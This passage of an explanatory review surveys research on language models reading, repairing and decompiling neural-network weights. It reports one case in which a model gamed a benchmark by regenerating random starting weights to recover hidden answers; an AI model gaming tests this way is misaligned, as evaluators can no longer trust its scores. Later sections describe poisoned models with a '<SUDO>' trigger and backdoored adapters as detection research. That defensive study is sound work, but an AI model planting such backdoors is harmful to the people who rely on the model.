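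The stronger conjecture appealed to Hilton and colleagues because it might have let them avoid defining "mechanistic". If some mechanistic estimate always strictly beat sampling, they might have found it by asking AI systems to search for anything that did, a purely mathematical goal. But a method that merely spaces its sample inputs more evenly often beats random sampling without explaining anything about the network. An AI system that met the AlgZoo challenge's numerical targets might have done only that, so somebody would still have to examine how its method worked.

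## Reading a network's weights without running it

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center worked extensively on a network with 432 weights and still couldn't fully explain it. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a network plays from a printout of its 17,253 weights. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones number by number, without training. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier programs built specifically to analyse or generate weights. Astra, by contrast, is a general-purpose model.

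### Eight experiments with different rules

Takehi and colleagues describe eight experiments, and Astra had more help in some than in others. Honnibal (2026) complained in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that their summary blurs these differences, and listed the conditions for each experiment. The table is based on that list. A "run" means executing the network on a batch of inputs.

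| Task | Weights | Tools and evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | none | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | none | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that gets a car stuck at a ramp | 172,000 | record of one failed attempt | success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Write networks for three small games | 20,000 | rules and source code of the games | beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
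| Find a text model's language and its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python | right for all 3 models |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs | beat trained networks |
| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 right |
| The same, with more evidence | 270 million | Python, attention patterns on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 runs | score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

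Astra therefore read existing weights without tools only when it named games and shapes and when it repaired the car's controller. Naming a game requires much less than explaining how a network plays it. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the inputs were labelled squares on a board, and that three lines of Python turn the first layer of weights into a map from which a person could recognise most of the games. Goworek and colleagues confirmed that Astra can name the games but found that it relies mostly on this layout.

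In the car repair, Astra changed 3.5 per cent of a trained network's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. This seems to be better evidence, but a model can also repair a network by overwriting its trained behaviour with a rule of its own. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), the researcher Lehmann found that Astra did this when it repaired game-playing networks. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired two other controllers, and both repaired networks follow textbook methods.

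Printing weights as text also limits the size of network that a model can read without tools. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, a network with 13,586 weights took about 63,000 tokens, the units in which language models process text. At that rate, a network with a million weights would take about 4.6 million tokens. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. Their networks made medical predictions, which probably require more exact arithmetic than recognising a game does.

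Astra used Python to recover part of the algorithm in three small text models. A transformer contains attention heads, which pass on information about earlier characters. A copying head passes this information on almost unchanged, which makes a character that appeared earlier more likely to appear again. Such a head can be detected by multiplying two of its weight matrices together. Astra chose this method without being told about it and listed exactly the heads that Takehi and colleagues had measured. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the measured head in all 15 attempts on similar models.

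Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that human researchers had already published this method. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who reverse-engineered the network that adds on a circle, similarly called Astra's work "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". These remarks count against the claim that Astra has a new kind of insight into weights, but not against the claim that the weights contain the algorithm. A known method that anyone can repeat is better evidence for the latter than an unexplained intuition would be.

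### Two repairs for the same fault

The most widely discussed result was the improvement in a language model's maths. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the limit on answer length, and it did so in 93 per cent of its answers to a standard set of 500 problems.

Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to find a direction in the activations associated with looping, a combination of values that rises when the model repeats itself. It then subtracted this direction from parts of two layers, which changed 0.016 per cent of the weights. After the edit, only 33 per cent of answers reached the limit, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Astra could hardly improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, so the edit seems to have raised the score by reducing looping, without adding any mathematical ability.

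*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) treats the choice of weights as a standard optimisation problem. A conventional solver took a couple of minutes, compared with about eight hours for Astra, and changed an eighth as many weights.

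Claude Opus 5.5 fixed the same model without changing the looping direction. It adjusted the model's final scores for the next word, including those for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The score on the same problems rose from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Part of the gain came from making the choice of words more random, which alone raised the score to about 21 or 22 per cent. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the reader has found the only cause of a fault, just as a circuit that works doesn't show that a network uses that circuit and no other. Both models ran Qwen on practice problems before they settled on an edit, so neither worked from the weights alone.

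### Turning a network back into Python

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the Breakout network into Python without running the network. Claude Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, as the network did.

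The two programs also describe the same strategy, which in outline is this:

```
target = column where the ball will come down
if paddle is left of target: move right
if paddle is right of target: move left
```

Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving. Four more compute the column where it will come down, allowing for any bounces, and the second layer uses this prediction to steer the paddle. The models found no connection from the bricks, so the bricks' positions don't affect the network's moves.

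The strategy matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the network. The two models had little to analyse, because only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero and only six of the 32 first-layer units do anything.

The large weights also helped. Suppose a unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the target by a weight, then applies the S-shaped function tanh. If the weight is 1,000, distances of one column and five columns both give 1 to many decimal places. The unit shows only which side the target is on, so one line of Python can replace it. With a weight of 0.08, the typical size in a trained network, the results would be about 0.08 and 0.38. Later units could then use every value in between, and a translation would have to keep track of them all.

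Knowledge of Breakout can't fully explain the models' success, because they also decompiled networks that played it badly. Three other language models had written Breakout networks that scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 recovered from these networks reproduced every move the researchers checked, including the mistakes. In another test, the two models received Astra's network without any information about the game. They still produced matching programs and worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid. Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the ball, its trail and the paddle.

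However, language models wrote all four networks, and none was produced by training. Maier describes this as compilation, in which Astra first designs a program and then expresses it in weights. The Turing Institute's results support this view, since earlier models could write a good strategy in Python about one model generation before they could write it as weights. Decompiling the network therefore recovers a plan that a model had made. The researchers did the work in three days. They relied on instructions to stop the models from running the network, though another AI agent later checked that the models had obeyed.

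For some tasks, nobody knows a short program that works well. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts were right 50 per cent of the time on average. A network of the same design trained on 60,000 images was right 97 per cent of the time, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write a digit network and found that it relied on the kind of hand-crafted techniques researchers used before deep learning. The trained network's weights evidently contain much about digits that Astra's rules left out, and a faithful translation into Python would have to include it.

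### Answers that the weights determine

For *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Ali Sharifi-Zarchi and Amir Bahmani of Stanford University built a much larger test, the Weight Engineering Benchmark (WEBench). It has 210 tasks on small networks, most of them in several versions (instances) with different weights. Some tasks require an answer to a question about a network, while others require a repaired, smaller or combined network. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train a network or adjust numbers to fit its outputs. It didn't run the network on almost half of the instances it passed.

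| What determines the correct answer | Instances | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 | 100% |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 271 | 256 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra never saw | 742 | 514 | 69% |

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights. In the other two, Astra had no weights to read and had to write a photo classifier from the class names. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they could show a solution was possible within the rules. Also counting the 149 misses for which they could not show this would lower the overall pass rate from 83 to 76 per cent.

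Learned weights by themselves caused Astra little trouble. It failed only 6 per cent of the instances with learned weights when the answer didn't depend on unseen data, but 31 per cent when it did. A classifier's weights determine its output for every possible image, but not which images are photographs of cats, so no analysis of the code alone could establish with certainty how well the classifier works on photographs.

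One task whose answer the weights do determine uses a 23-unit network that feeds its results back into itself, as the oscillator does. The network contains counters, and each of its four outputs eventually repeats. Astra had to give the exact number of steps before each output repeats. That number could exceed ten trillion, but a single run could show only 1,024 steps.

Astra first rescaled the units until every weight was a whole number. This does not change the network's output, because halving the weights out of a ReLU unit cancels the effect of doubling the weights into it. Astra could then identify pairs of units that count up to a fixed number and start again, and other units that switch on when several counters reach certain values at the same step.

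Astra used the Chinese remainder theorem to find out when that happens. Suppose one counter reaches its value at steps 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on, and another at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. The periods are 4 and 6, and their greatest common divisor is 2, so according to the theorem the two events coincide at some point if and only if their starting steps differ by a multiple of 2. Here they differ by 2, and the events coincide at step 9 and every 12 steps after that, 12 being the least common multiple of 4 and 6. If the second counter reached its value at steps 2, 8, 14 and so on, the events would never coincide, because the first would always fall on an odd step and the second on an even one.

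In one of WEBench's networks, the periods are 152 and 428, with a greatest common divisor of 4. The events coincide every 152 × 428 / 4 = 16,264 steps. Each coincidence moves a chain of four further counters, which count to 488, 234, 66 and 220, so the last output repeats after

16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760

steps. Astra solved all 20 instances of this task without running a network once.

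### Statistics left behind by training

Learned weights sometimes come with information about the data they were trained on. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of cat and dog breeds to photographs with some of their colour values missing. Astra received no photographs, but the network stored the variance of each of 96 first-layer filters' outputs over the training photographs.

Suppose two colour values have variances of 4 and 9, and their sum has a variance of 19. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, which measures how much the values rise and fall together. The covariance is therefore (19 − 4 − 9) / 2 = 3. If the second value is missing, the best linear estimate of it is its average plus 3/4 of the amount by which the first value exceeds its own average.

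Astra solved 96 equations of this kind for 78 unknown variances and covariances, and wrote the resulting estimates of the missing colours into the first layer. It passed 49 of 50 instances. The variances stored in the classifier were a by-product of a standard training method, but they gave Astra some of the information about real photographs that the task had withheld.

### Assumptions that Astra didn't check

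Astra had to merge networks in two tasks, and the results depended heavily on checking an assumption. A ReLU unit replaces negative sums with zero. If its sum is never negative, the unit leaves the sum unchanged and can be merged with other such units into a weighted sum. In the first task, the units received features that are never negative, and most had no negative weights. Astra proved from this that those units' sums could not be negative for any photograph, merged them, and passed all 70 instances.

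In the second task, Astra assumed the same about some units without proof and tested its merged networks on artificial images. One of these networks agreed with the original on all 36 test images but was 13 percentage points less accurate on photographs. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined a failed attempt in which all 83 units that Astra had merged received negative sums on photographs. Restoring those units removed the loss of accuracy.

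Astra also failed all ten instances of a task that looks easier. The task starts with a classifier that scores a photograph for each of 20 breeds by multiplying 128 features by that breed's weights and adding the products. Astra had to replace the breeds with ten classes, each made of two breeds that look alike. It gave each class the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and submitted the result without testing it.

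Averaging the two breeds' weights is wrong because a photograph shows only one of the breeds. If a photograph scores 8 for its own breed and 2 for the similar one, their joint class scores 5 and loses to any class that scores 6. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature works better, because the features are never negative and the joint class therefore scores at least 8. This rule passed eight of the ten instances. Astra found the rule itself, but only after Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani added a sentence to the task saying that the features are never negative. Astra hadn't used this fact before, although the architecture in the code already implied it.

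### Newer models and other tests

Newer models have overcome many of these failures. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested seven other models on 30 instances from ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 43 per cent, and its successor Astra 6.2 passed 97 per cent. On the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, passes rose from 1 to 14. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 76 per cent of the 30 instances, while none of the three open-weight models passed more than 20 per cent.

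The selection exaggerates Astra 6.2's lead, because Astra might have passed some of the same instances on a second attempt. Even so, Astra 6.2 solved nearly all of these cases using the weights, a few runs and some general knowledge of photographs. Most of Astra's failures on them were therefore due to its own limits rather than a lack of information.

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In early versions of some WEBench tasks, training had left a few of a network's random starting weights unchanged. Astra used them to work out the random number generator's settings, regenerated the other starting weights and used those to find the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani discarded these results and rebuilt the tasks. One task asks which breed each output of a classifier stands for. Astra passed it in four of five attempts before the rebuild and in none of five afterwards.

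*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. In the ten reading tasks, the models could not run a network, and software monitored their calculations for attempts to do so indirectly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74.

The models did much worse when they had to decide whether a language model lacked an ability or had it but could not use it because of a fault. Editing the weights can help only in the second case, as it did with Qwen's maths. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. These results come from one or two attempts at each task. They are also lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any attempt that the monitoring software flagged and had not yet reviewed those attempts.

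### A model trained to read weights

Models such as Astra read weights as text or analyse them with programs. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a much smaller language model, with about 3 billion weights, to take another network's weights directly as input. Their method converts each row of a weight matrix into the kind of internal signal the model uses for a word, and adds a tag showing which matrix the row came from.

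They first trained the model to predict the outputs of tiny transformers, using a new transformer at every training step so that the model couldn't memorise any of them. It learned to multiply rows of weights by inputs, but when it had to calculate the result of a whole transformer block at once, it took a shortcut and its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent. A transformer block adds its result to its own input, and a program that ignores the weights and looks only at that input is also right 45 per cent of the time.

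Kabra and colleagues then had the model multiply by one weight matrix at a time while ordinary code carried out the steps in between. Its accuracy rose to 99 per cent on transformers it hadn't seen in training. The model could evidently read the weights precisely, but it only used them to run the network in another way, which doesn't explain how the network works.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about weights, such as whether a network has units that never switch on. The training networks had various harmless defects but no back doors. A back door is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain trigger. The researchers then used the model's answers to give new networks a suspicion score. For the simplest type of back door, a network with a back door scored higher than a clean one 93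 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A threshold that caught 94 per cent of the back doors also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks.

The figure fell to 81 per cent when the test mixed four types of back door, including some designed to leave little trace in the weights. On the simplest type in this mixed test, the researchers' hand-designed statistic scored 93 per cent and the model scored 89. On a much fainter version of the same back door, the statistic scored 45 per cent, worse than guessing, and the model scored 77.

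Kabra and colleagues also tried starting the second experiment from the model that had learned to simulate transformers. This reduced the result on the mixed test from 81 to 73 per cent, so being able to calculate a network's outputs did little to help the model diagnose it. They acknowledge that their model detects statistical side effects of back doors and not the mechanism itself. All the networks it read had about 2,000 weights, and they expect feeding in whole weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million weights.

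## Whether weights reveal what a network is about

A reader can calculate everything a network computes and still not know whether its ten outputs stand for animals, vehicles or kinds of food. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, by Nazmus Sakib Ahmed of BRAC University, tests how well Claude Opus 5.5 can work out what image classifiers were trained to recognise from their weights. Ahmed trained the classifiers on five collections of images and gave Claude about 125,000 weights at a time as plain text, with no access to tools. The prompt described the architecture and identified the three input channels as red, green and blue, but didn't name the collection or its classes.

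For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the standard collection of small photographs, the model named the collection in both of the first two runs. In two later runs it named all ten classes and assigned each to the right output.

### Outputs in a new order

CIFAR-10 numbers its classes in a standard order, with the four vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the six animals at 2 to 7. The weights reflect this division. In one network, seven units have weights of one sign to all the vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to all the animal outputs.

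To find out whether the model had recognised the classes or only remembered their order, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of this network. The vehicles moved as follows:

| Output | Class after renumbering | Class in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | airplane | bird |
| 4 | automobile | deer |
| 5 | ship | dog |
| 7 | truck | horse |

The renumbering didn't change the workings of the network, which still classified 82 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, so it had evidently read the weights. But it then concluded that the groups fitted the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it mistook the automobile and truck classes for deer and horse.

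The model also reported that the outputs it took for cat and dog had opposing weights, which would be odd for two such similar animals. The weights were opposed because output 5 now stood for ship, while output 3 still stood for an animal. The model listed the oddity as evidence against CIFAR-10 and never suggested that someone might have changed the order of the classes.

The model could have caught the mistake from the sizes of the groups. CIFAR-10 has four vehicles and six animals, so the group of four must be the vehicles, whatever the order. Part of the failure was therefore the model's own. However, the sizes don't show which of the four is the ship, and the model had noted a similar limit when it read the original network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It wrote that it relied on the standard order to tell cat from dog or airplane from ship.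 Its perfect scores on the unaltered networks are therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a cat in the weights.

In another control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each of the network's 22 arrays of numbers, which reduced its accuracy to 8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The model still answered CIFAR-10, but its stated confidence fell from 90 to 45 per cent. It correctly reported that the division into vehicles and animals was missing, and stated that it had chosen CIFAR-10 partly because the collection is so common. It didn't detect the scrambling, and it cited differences between the colour channels as evidence of colour photographs. By its measure, 3 of the 16 filters in the first layer showed a large difference before the scrambling and 2 did afterwards.

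### Satellite images read as animals

One of Ahmed's networks classifies small satellite images as barren land, buildings, grassland, roads, trees or water with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was 70 per cent confident that the network classified photographs of animals, and got none of the six classes right.

The model nevertheless described some of the structure correctly. It identified a feature as responding to dark green and favouring output 4. The feature does respond to green, and output 4 is trees, but the model labelled that output "frog". It also found that outputs 1 and 3 are closely related, though it labelled them "cat" and "dog" when they are buildings and roads. It got the structure wrong for output 0, which it labelled "bird" partly because it misread a feature as responding to blue. That feature responds less to bluer images.

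The model made similar mistakes with Ahmed's other networks. It misidentified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks, and none of its answers mentioned food. It also misidentified two networks trained on handwritten Japanese characters as networks trained on MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits.

The model used an ingenious test to conclude that the images of Japanese characters were grey, even though the prompt described them as colour images. It was right, as Ahmed had copied each grey image into all three colour channels. Weights applied to identical channels receive identical changes during training, so the differences between them don't change. With the usual starting values, such a difference can't exceed 0.385, and the largest in the first network was 0.367. The test isn't conclusive, though, because two of the networks trained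 on colour photographs of food also stayed below the limit.

The weights did influence the model's answers. With the same wording and architecture, the model described colour photographs of objects for a CIFAR-10 network and grey strokes for a network trained on the Japanese characters. It seems to have calculated some real properties of the weights, then chosen the most familiar dataset that fitted them reasonably well.

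This account rests on little data. Ahmed ran most tests once, on networks trained once, and ran the renumbering test only once. The question in that run also invited the model to name a well-known collection, which may have encouraged it to use the standard order. The food networks were trained on only 2,400 images and were right at most 58 per cent of the time, so their weights may have contained little information about food. The model also had to do all its arithmetic without a calculator. By its own account, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those between. With Python, it might have traced the green feature through every layer, but that wouldn't have shown that the green things were trees.

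### Games recognised from where things appear

Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra did much better at naming the game a network was trained to play. Goworek and colleagues gave both models the four networks that Takehi and colleagues had trained to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Each model had three runs on each network and named the right game in all 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance.

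Willison (2026) confirmed in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that the prompts for the four games differed only in the weights. A much smaller model, running on Willison's laptop, recognised Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man in one attempt each. Goworek and colleagues found the same model less reliable over many attempts. It named the right game 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the weights were shuffled.

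The games are easier to recognise because most of the weights in these networks are connected to an input for a known square and a known kind of object. The board has 100 squares, each with five input channels that have labels such as "agent", "moving objects" and "reward targets". These 500 inputs each connect to the 32 units in the first layer, which accounts for 16,000 of the 17,253 weights.

In training, each step changes one of these weights by an amount proportional to the input that it multiplies:

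```
change in weight = -(learning rate) * (error signal) * (input)
```

If the agent never enters a certain square, that input is always zero, and the 32 weights attached to it keep their small random starting values. The weights attached to squares the agent enters usually grow. The size of the weights therefore roughly shows where each kind of object appeared during training. In the Breakout network, the large weights in the agent channel form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In the Pong network they form a column, and in the Pac-Man network they form the corridors of a maze.

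The channel labels let a reader recognise this record as a description of a game. Without them, the reader could see that something moves along the bottom row but would have to guess that it is the player. A reader can learn much less from Ahmed's image classifiers. Their only channel labels are colours, and their first layer applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so its weights don't correspond to particular places.

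Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games that weren't in the original test, and asked Astra about each of them three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Name it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a 3 × 3 grid, some of them dangerous | Doing nothing hits the mole | Whac-A-Mole, all three times |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship | The agent moves down and sideways past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row | The spaceship fires the hazards | Frogger, all three times |
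| A shooter moves along the middle row | The agent's row and the targets | "Up" and "down" fire shots (missed in two runs) | A game like Asterix, twice |

Astra was clearly reading the layout from the weights. In an earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for much less time, only six holes mattered. Astra identified those six, though it mistook the game for a treasure hunt.

The effects of the actions are harder to recover, because they depend on the game's code, which Astra didn't have. The weights determine when the network chooses "up", but not whether "up" moves the agent or fires a gun. Astra could still look for indirect evidence. In one run on the shooting game, it noticed that "up" and "down" had strong weights although the agent never left its row, and inferred, with 64 per cent confidence, that these actions fired at targets above and below.

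Some of the misses concern information that the weights should contain. In the Whac-A-Mole network, doing nothing had the lowest bias (the constant added to an action's score), so Astra thought the network avoided it. But a network that plays well must do nothing whenever it is next to or on its target mole, and a fuller analysis of the weights should reveal this rule.

### Translation without a dictionary

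Text embeddings also provide evidence that structure can be rich enough to determine meanings without labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models can give the same sentence quite different lists, but Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text embedded by both.

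They gave the program a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages, and trained it to meet three conditions. Another network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Translating an embedding there and back should return the original. Texts whose embeddings are close together should stay close after translation. Leaving out the second or third condition made the translations useless.

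Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by finding the nearest to it among 8,192 real embeddings, only one of which belonged to the same text. For models built on different underlying networks, the nearest was the right one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, but almost never without translation. The researchers could also tell from the translations what some texts were about. For certain pairs of models, they could recover some information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 company emails.

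The method worked less well on material unlike what it was trained on. On medical records, the share of correct matches fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. Between text models and CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. For one pair of models, the share was 92 per cent with a million embeddings from the first model, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

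These results count against the view that names can never come from structure. Newman's objection that a bare structure fits almost anything doesn't apply, because the relations here are similarities between real texts, and most pairings of the two sets would fit them badly. But the observer in this experiment has a lot that someone with a network's weights might not have. The observer has two sets of embeddings, which are activations, each from a million real passages, knows that the hidden texts are in English, and can run the second model on any sentence. That model supplies the meanings, and the structure shows which unknown embedding corresponds to which known one.

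*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) attempts something similar for images and words. Its method uses only the similarities among the images and among the words, and looks for the pairing that makes the two sets of similarities agree best. Its matches were better than chance, and the researchers built a simple image classifier that needed no labelled examples. They regard large-scale matching as unsolved.

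### Labels and symmetry

A small invented case shows what such matching can and can't settle. Suppose a classifier has three outputs, X, Y and Z, and its weights show how similar they are: 0.8 for X and Y, 0.2 for X and Z, and 0.1 for Y and Z. The reader knows that the classes are cat, dog and truck. In another model, which does have names, the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for dog and truck, and 0.1 for cat and truck. To score a labelling, one can multiply the corresponding similarities and add up the products:

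| X | Y | Z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | truck | 0.69 |
| cat | dog | truck | 0.68 |
| dog | truck | cat | 0.33 |
| cat | truck | dog | 0.26 |
| truck | dog | cat | 0.26 |
| truck | cat | dog | 0.20 |

Z is clearly the truck. The best labelling makes X the dog, but by such a narrow margin that a small measurement error could reverse the result. If cats and dogs were equally similar to trucks, the first two rows would tie, and even perfect measurements would not separate them.

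In general, structure fixes labels only up to its symmetries, which are the rearrangements of its parts that leave every relation between them unchanged. In the tied case, exchanging X and Y is a symmetry. Applying a symmetry to a labelling that fits gives another that fits equally well, and any two labellings that fit exactly differ only by a symmetry. So if any labelling fits exactly, the number of labellings that fit equals the number of symmetries, including the one that moves nothing.

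More structure helps identify what a network is about only if it breaks a symmetry. A table of all sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Yet if someone replaced its numbers with meaningless tokens, 112 ways of assigning numbers to the tokens would still fit, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor keeps every sum correct. Doubling, for example, turns 1 + 3 = 4 into 2 + 6 = 8.

The rule also shows how much the structure that Claude Opus 5.5 described in the CIFAR-10 network could help a reader who knew the ten class names but not their order. Ten names can be assigned to ten outputs in 3,628,800 ways. Knowing which four outputs are vehicles and which six are animals reduces this to 4! × 6! = 17,280. Suppose the weights also show that airplane pairs with ship, automobile with truck, cat with dog, and deer with horse, while bird and frog have no partner. The reader could still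 swap the members of each pair, the two vehicle pairs, the two animal pairs, or bird and frog, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 labellings. The strengths of the similarities could reduce this number further if the reader can measure them well enough and knows what they should be.

In practice, a near-symmetry can cause as much trouble as an exact one. In one task in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Astra had to match the outputs of a classifier to 12 breeds of cat and dog. It relied on similarities between weights, and it failed if it swapped even one pair of look-alike breeds. Astra passed 2 of the 12 instances in which it was given only three of the names or none.

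### Facts that supply the names

In the CIFAR-10 example, naming one member of each of the four pairs, and either bird or frog, reduces the 128 possible labellings to one. If a reader learns which output is the cat, for instance, its partner must be the dog. A reader who may run the network could also get these five names from labelled photographs.

Names for some of the outputs help only if the reader also knows, or can guess, the network's subject. The symmetry rule gives the number of ways to fit labels from one subject, but doesn't show which subject is right. The related outputs in the satellite network could be buildings and roads, or cat and dog. A list of the six land types would have ruled out the frog and given the reader good reason to connect the green feature with trees or grassland.

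Information about the inputs can help identify a network's subject, as the channel labels did for the games. So can the reader's prior knowledge. When Goworek and colleagues withheld the game's identity, Claude Opus 5.5 could still recognise the ball in Astra's Breakout network, presumably because the rules for following a ball are distinctive and fitted a game it had learned about. If the rules had also fitted another game it had learned about, it would have needed another fact to choose between them.

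When a network's outputs act on something, the reader must also know what they are connected to. Astra could have learned from the shooting game's code that "up" fires a shot, just as an engineer who knows about the sensors and the mechanical arm can call a gate AND or OR. Most of Astra's failures on the wider set of weight-reading tasks depended on photographs it hadn't seen, which were also outside the weights.

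## Searching language models for hidden behaviour

Language models usually come with an account of how their builders trained them and what they are for, but that account may be incomplete. Somebody may have slipped harmful examples into the training data, or the model may have learned something its builders never noticed. Finding such behaviour is harder than naming a game, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for and only a single phrase may trigger it.

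### Poisoned models and adapters

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find hidden behaviour from weights alone. They gave it two language models of 190 million weights each as text files, without Python, and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model had learned to write gibberish after the keyword `<SUDO>`. The examples that taught this were spread throughout training in one version, and came in a short period of extra training at the end in another.

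The researchers also tested adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model to change its behaviour. They gave Astra pairs of adapters, one harmless and one malicious, to tell apart. The harmless ones made a model talk as if to a child, or like a gloomy robot. The malicious ones made it lie or try to scam people. In the hardest test, the malicious adapter had a back door, so the model inserted harmful links or refused to help only after a keyword appeared.

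| What Astra had to pick out | Right answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Adapter that lies or scams | 23 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a back door | 30 of 64 | 32 |

Guessing would give seven or more out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, so the second result is weak. Guessing would give 23 or more out of 32 only about 1 per cent of the time, but there were just two adapters of each kind, and Astra may have detected something peculiar to those four. Astra never found a keyword or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did.

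Astra relied on the same evidence in every run of the first test. A language model's vocabulary includes special markers that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, and each has its own row of weights. If a marker never occurs in training, its row still looks like random starting values. Several of these rows looked untouched in the clean model but had clearly changed in the poisoned one, so Astra concluded that the markers were the trigger. However, the researchers had trained the poisoned model to write gibberish drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including the markers. The changed rows were probably traces of that training output, not of the trigger keyword.

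The model poisoned at the end of training was the clean model trained a little further, so the two differed only by small changes spread across all their weights. The poisoned model had learned to carry on with gibberish, but Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text marker and concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

In the first test, Astra detected a real difference in how the two models had been trained but explained it wrongly. An inspector who had only one model, and didn't know whether anything was wrong with it, would have had less evidence. An attacker who made the gibberish from common words would presumably have left the special markers alone. But a back door that evades known tests can still leave traces. Kabra and colleagues trained back doors into tiny networks while penalising every statistic that their simple detectors measured. The model they had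 trained to read weights still scored a network with such a back door as more suspicious than a clean one 82 per cent of the time.

### Auditing games

An inspector who is allowed to run a model can test such guesses. Astra could have typed the special markers into the poisoned model and seen whether they produced gibberish. But nobody can properly score an inspection of a commercial model, because nobody knows everything that is hidden in it. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

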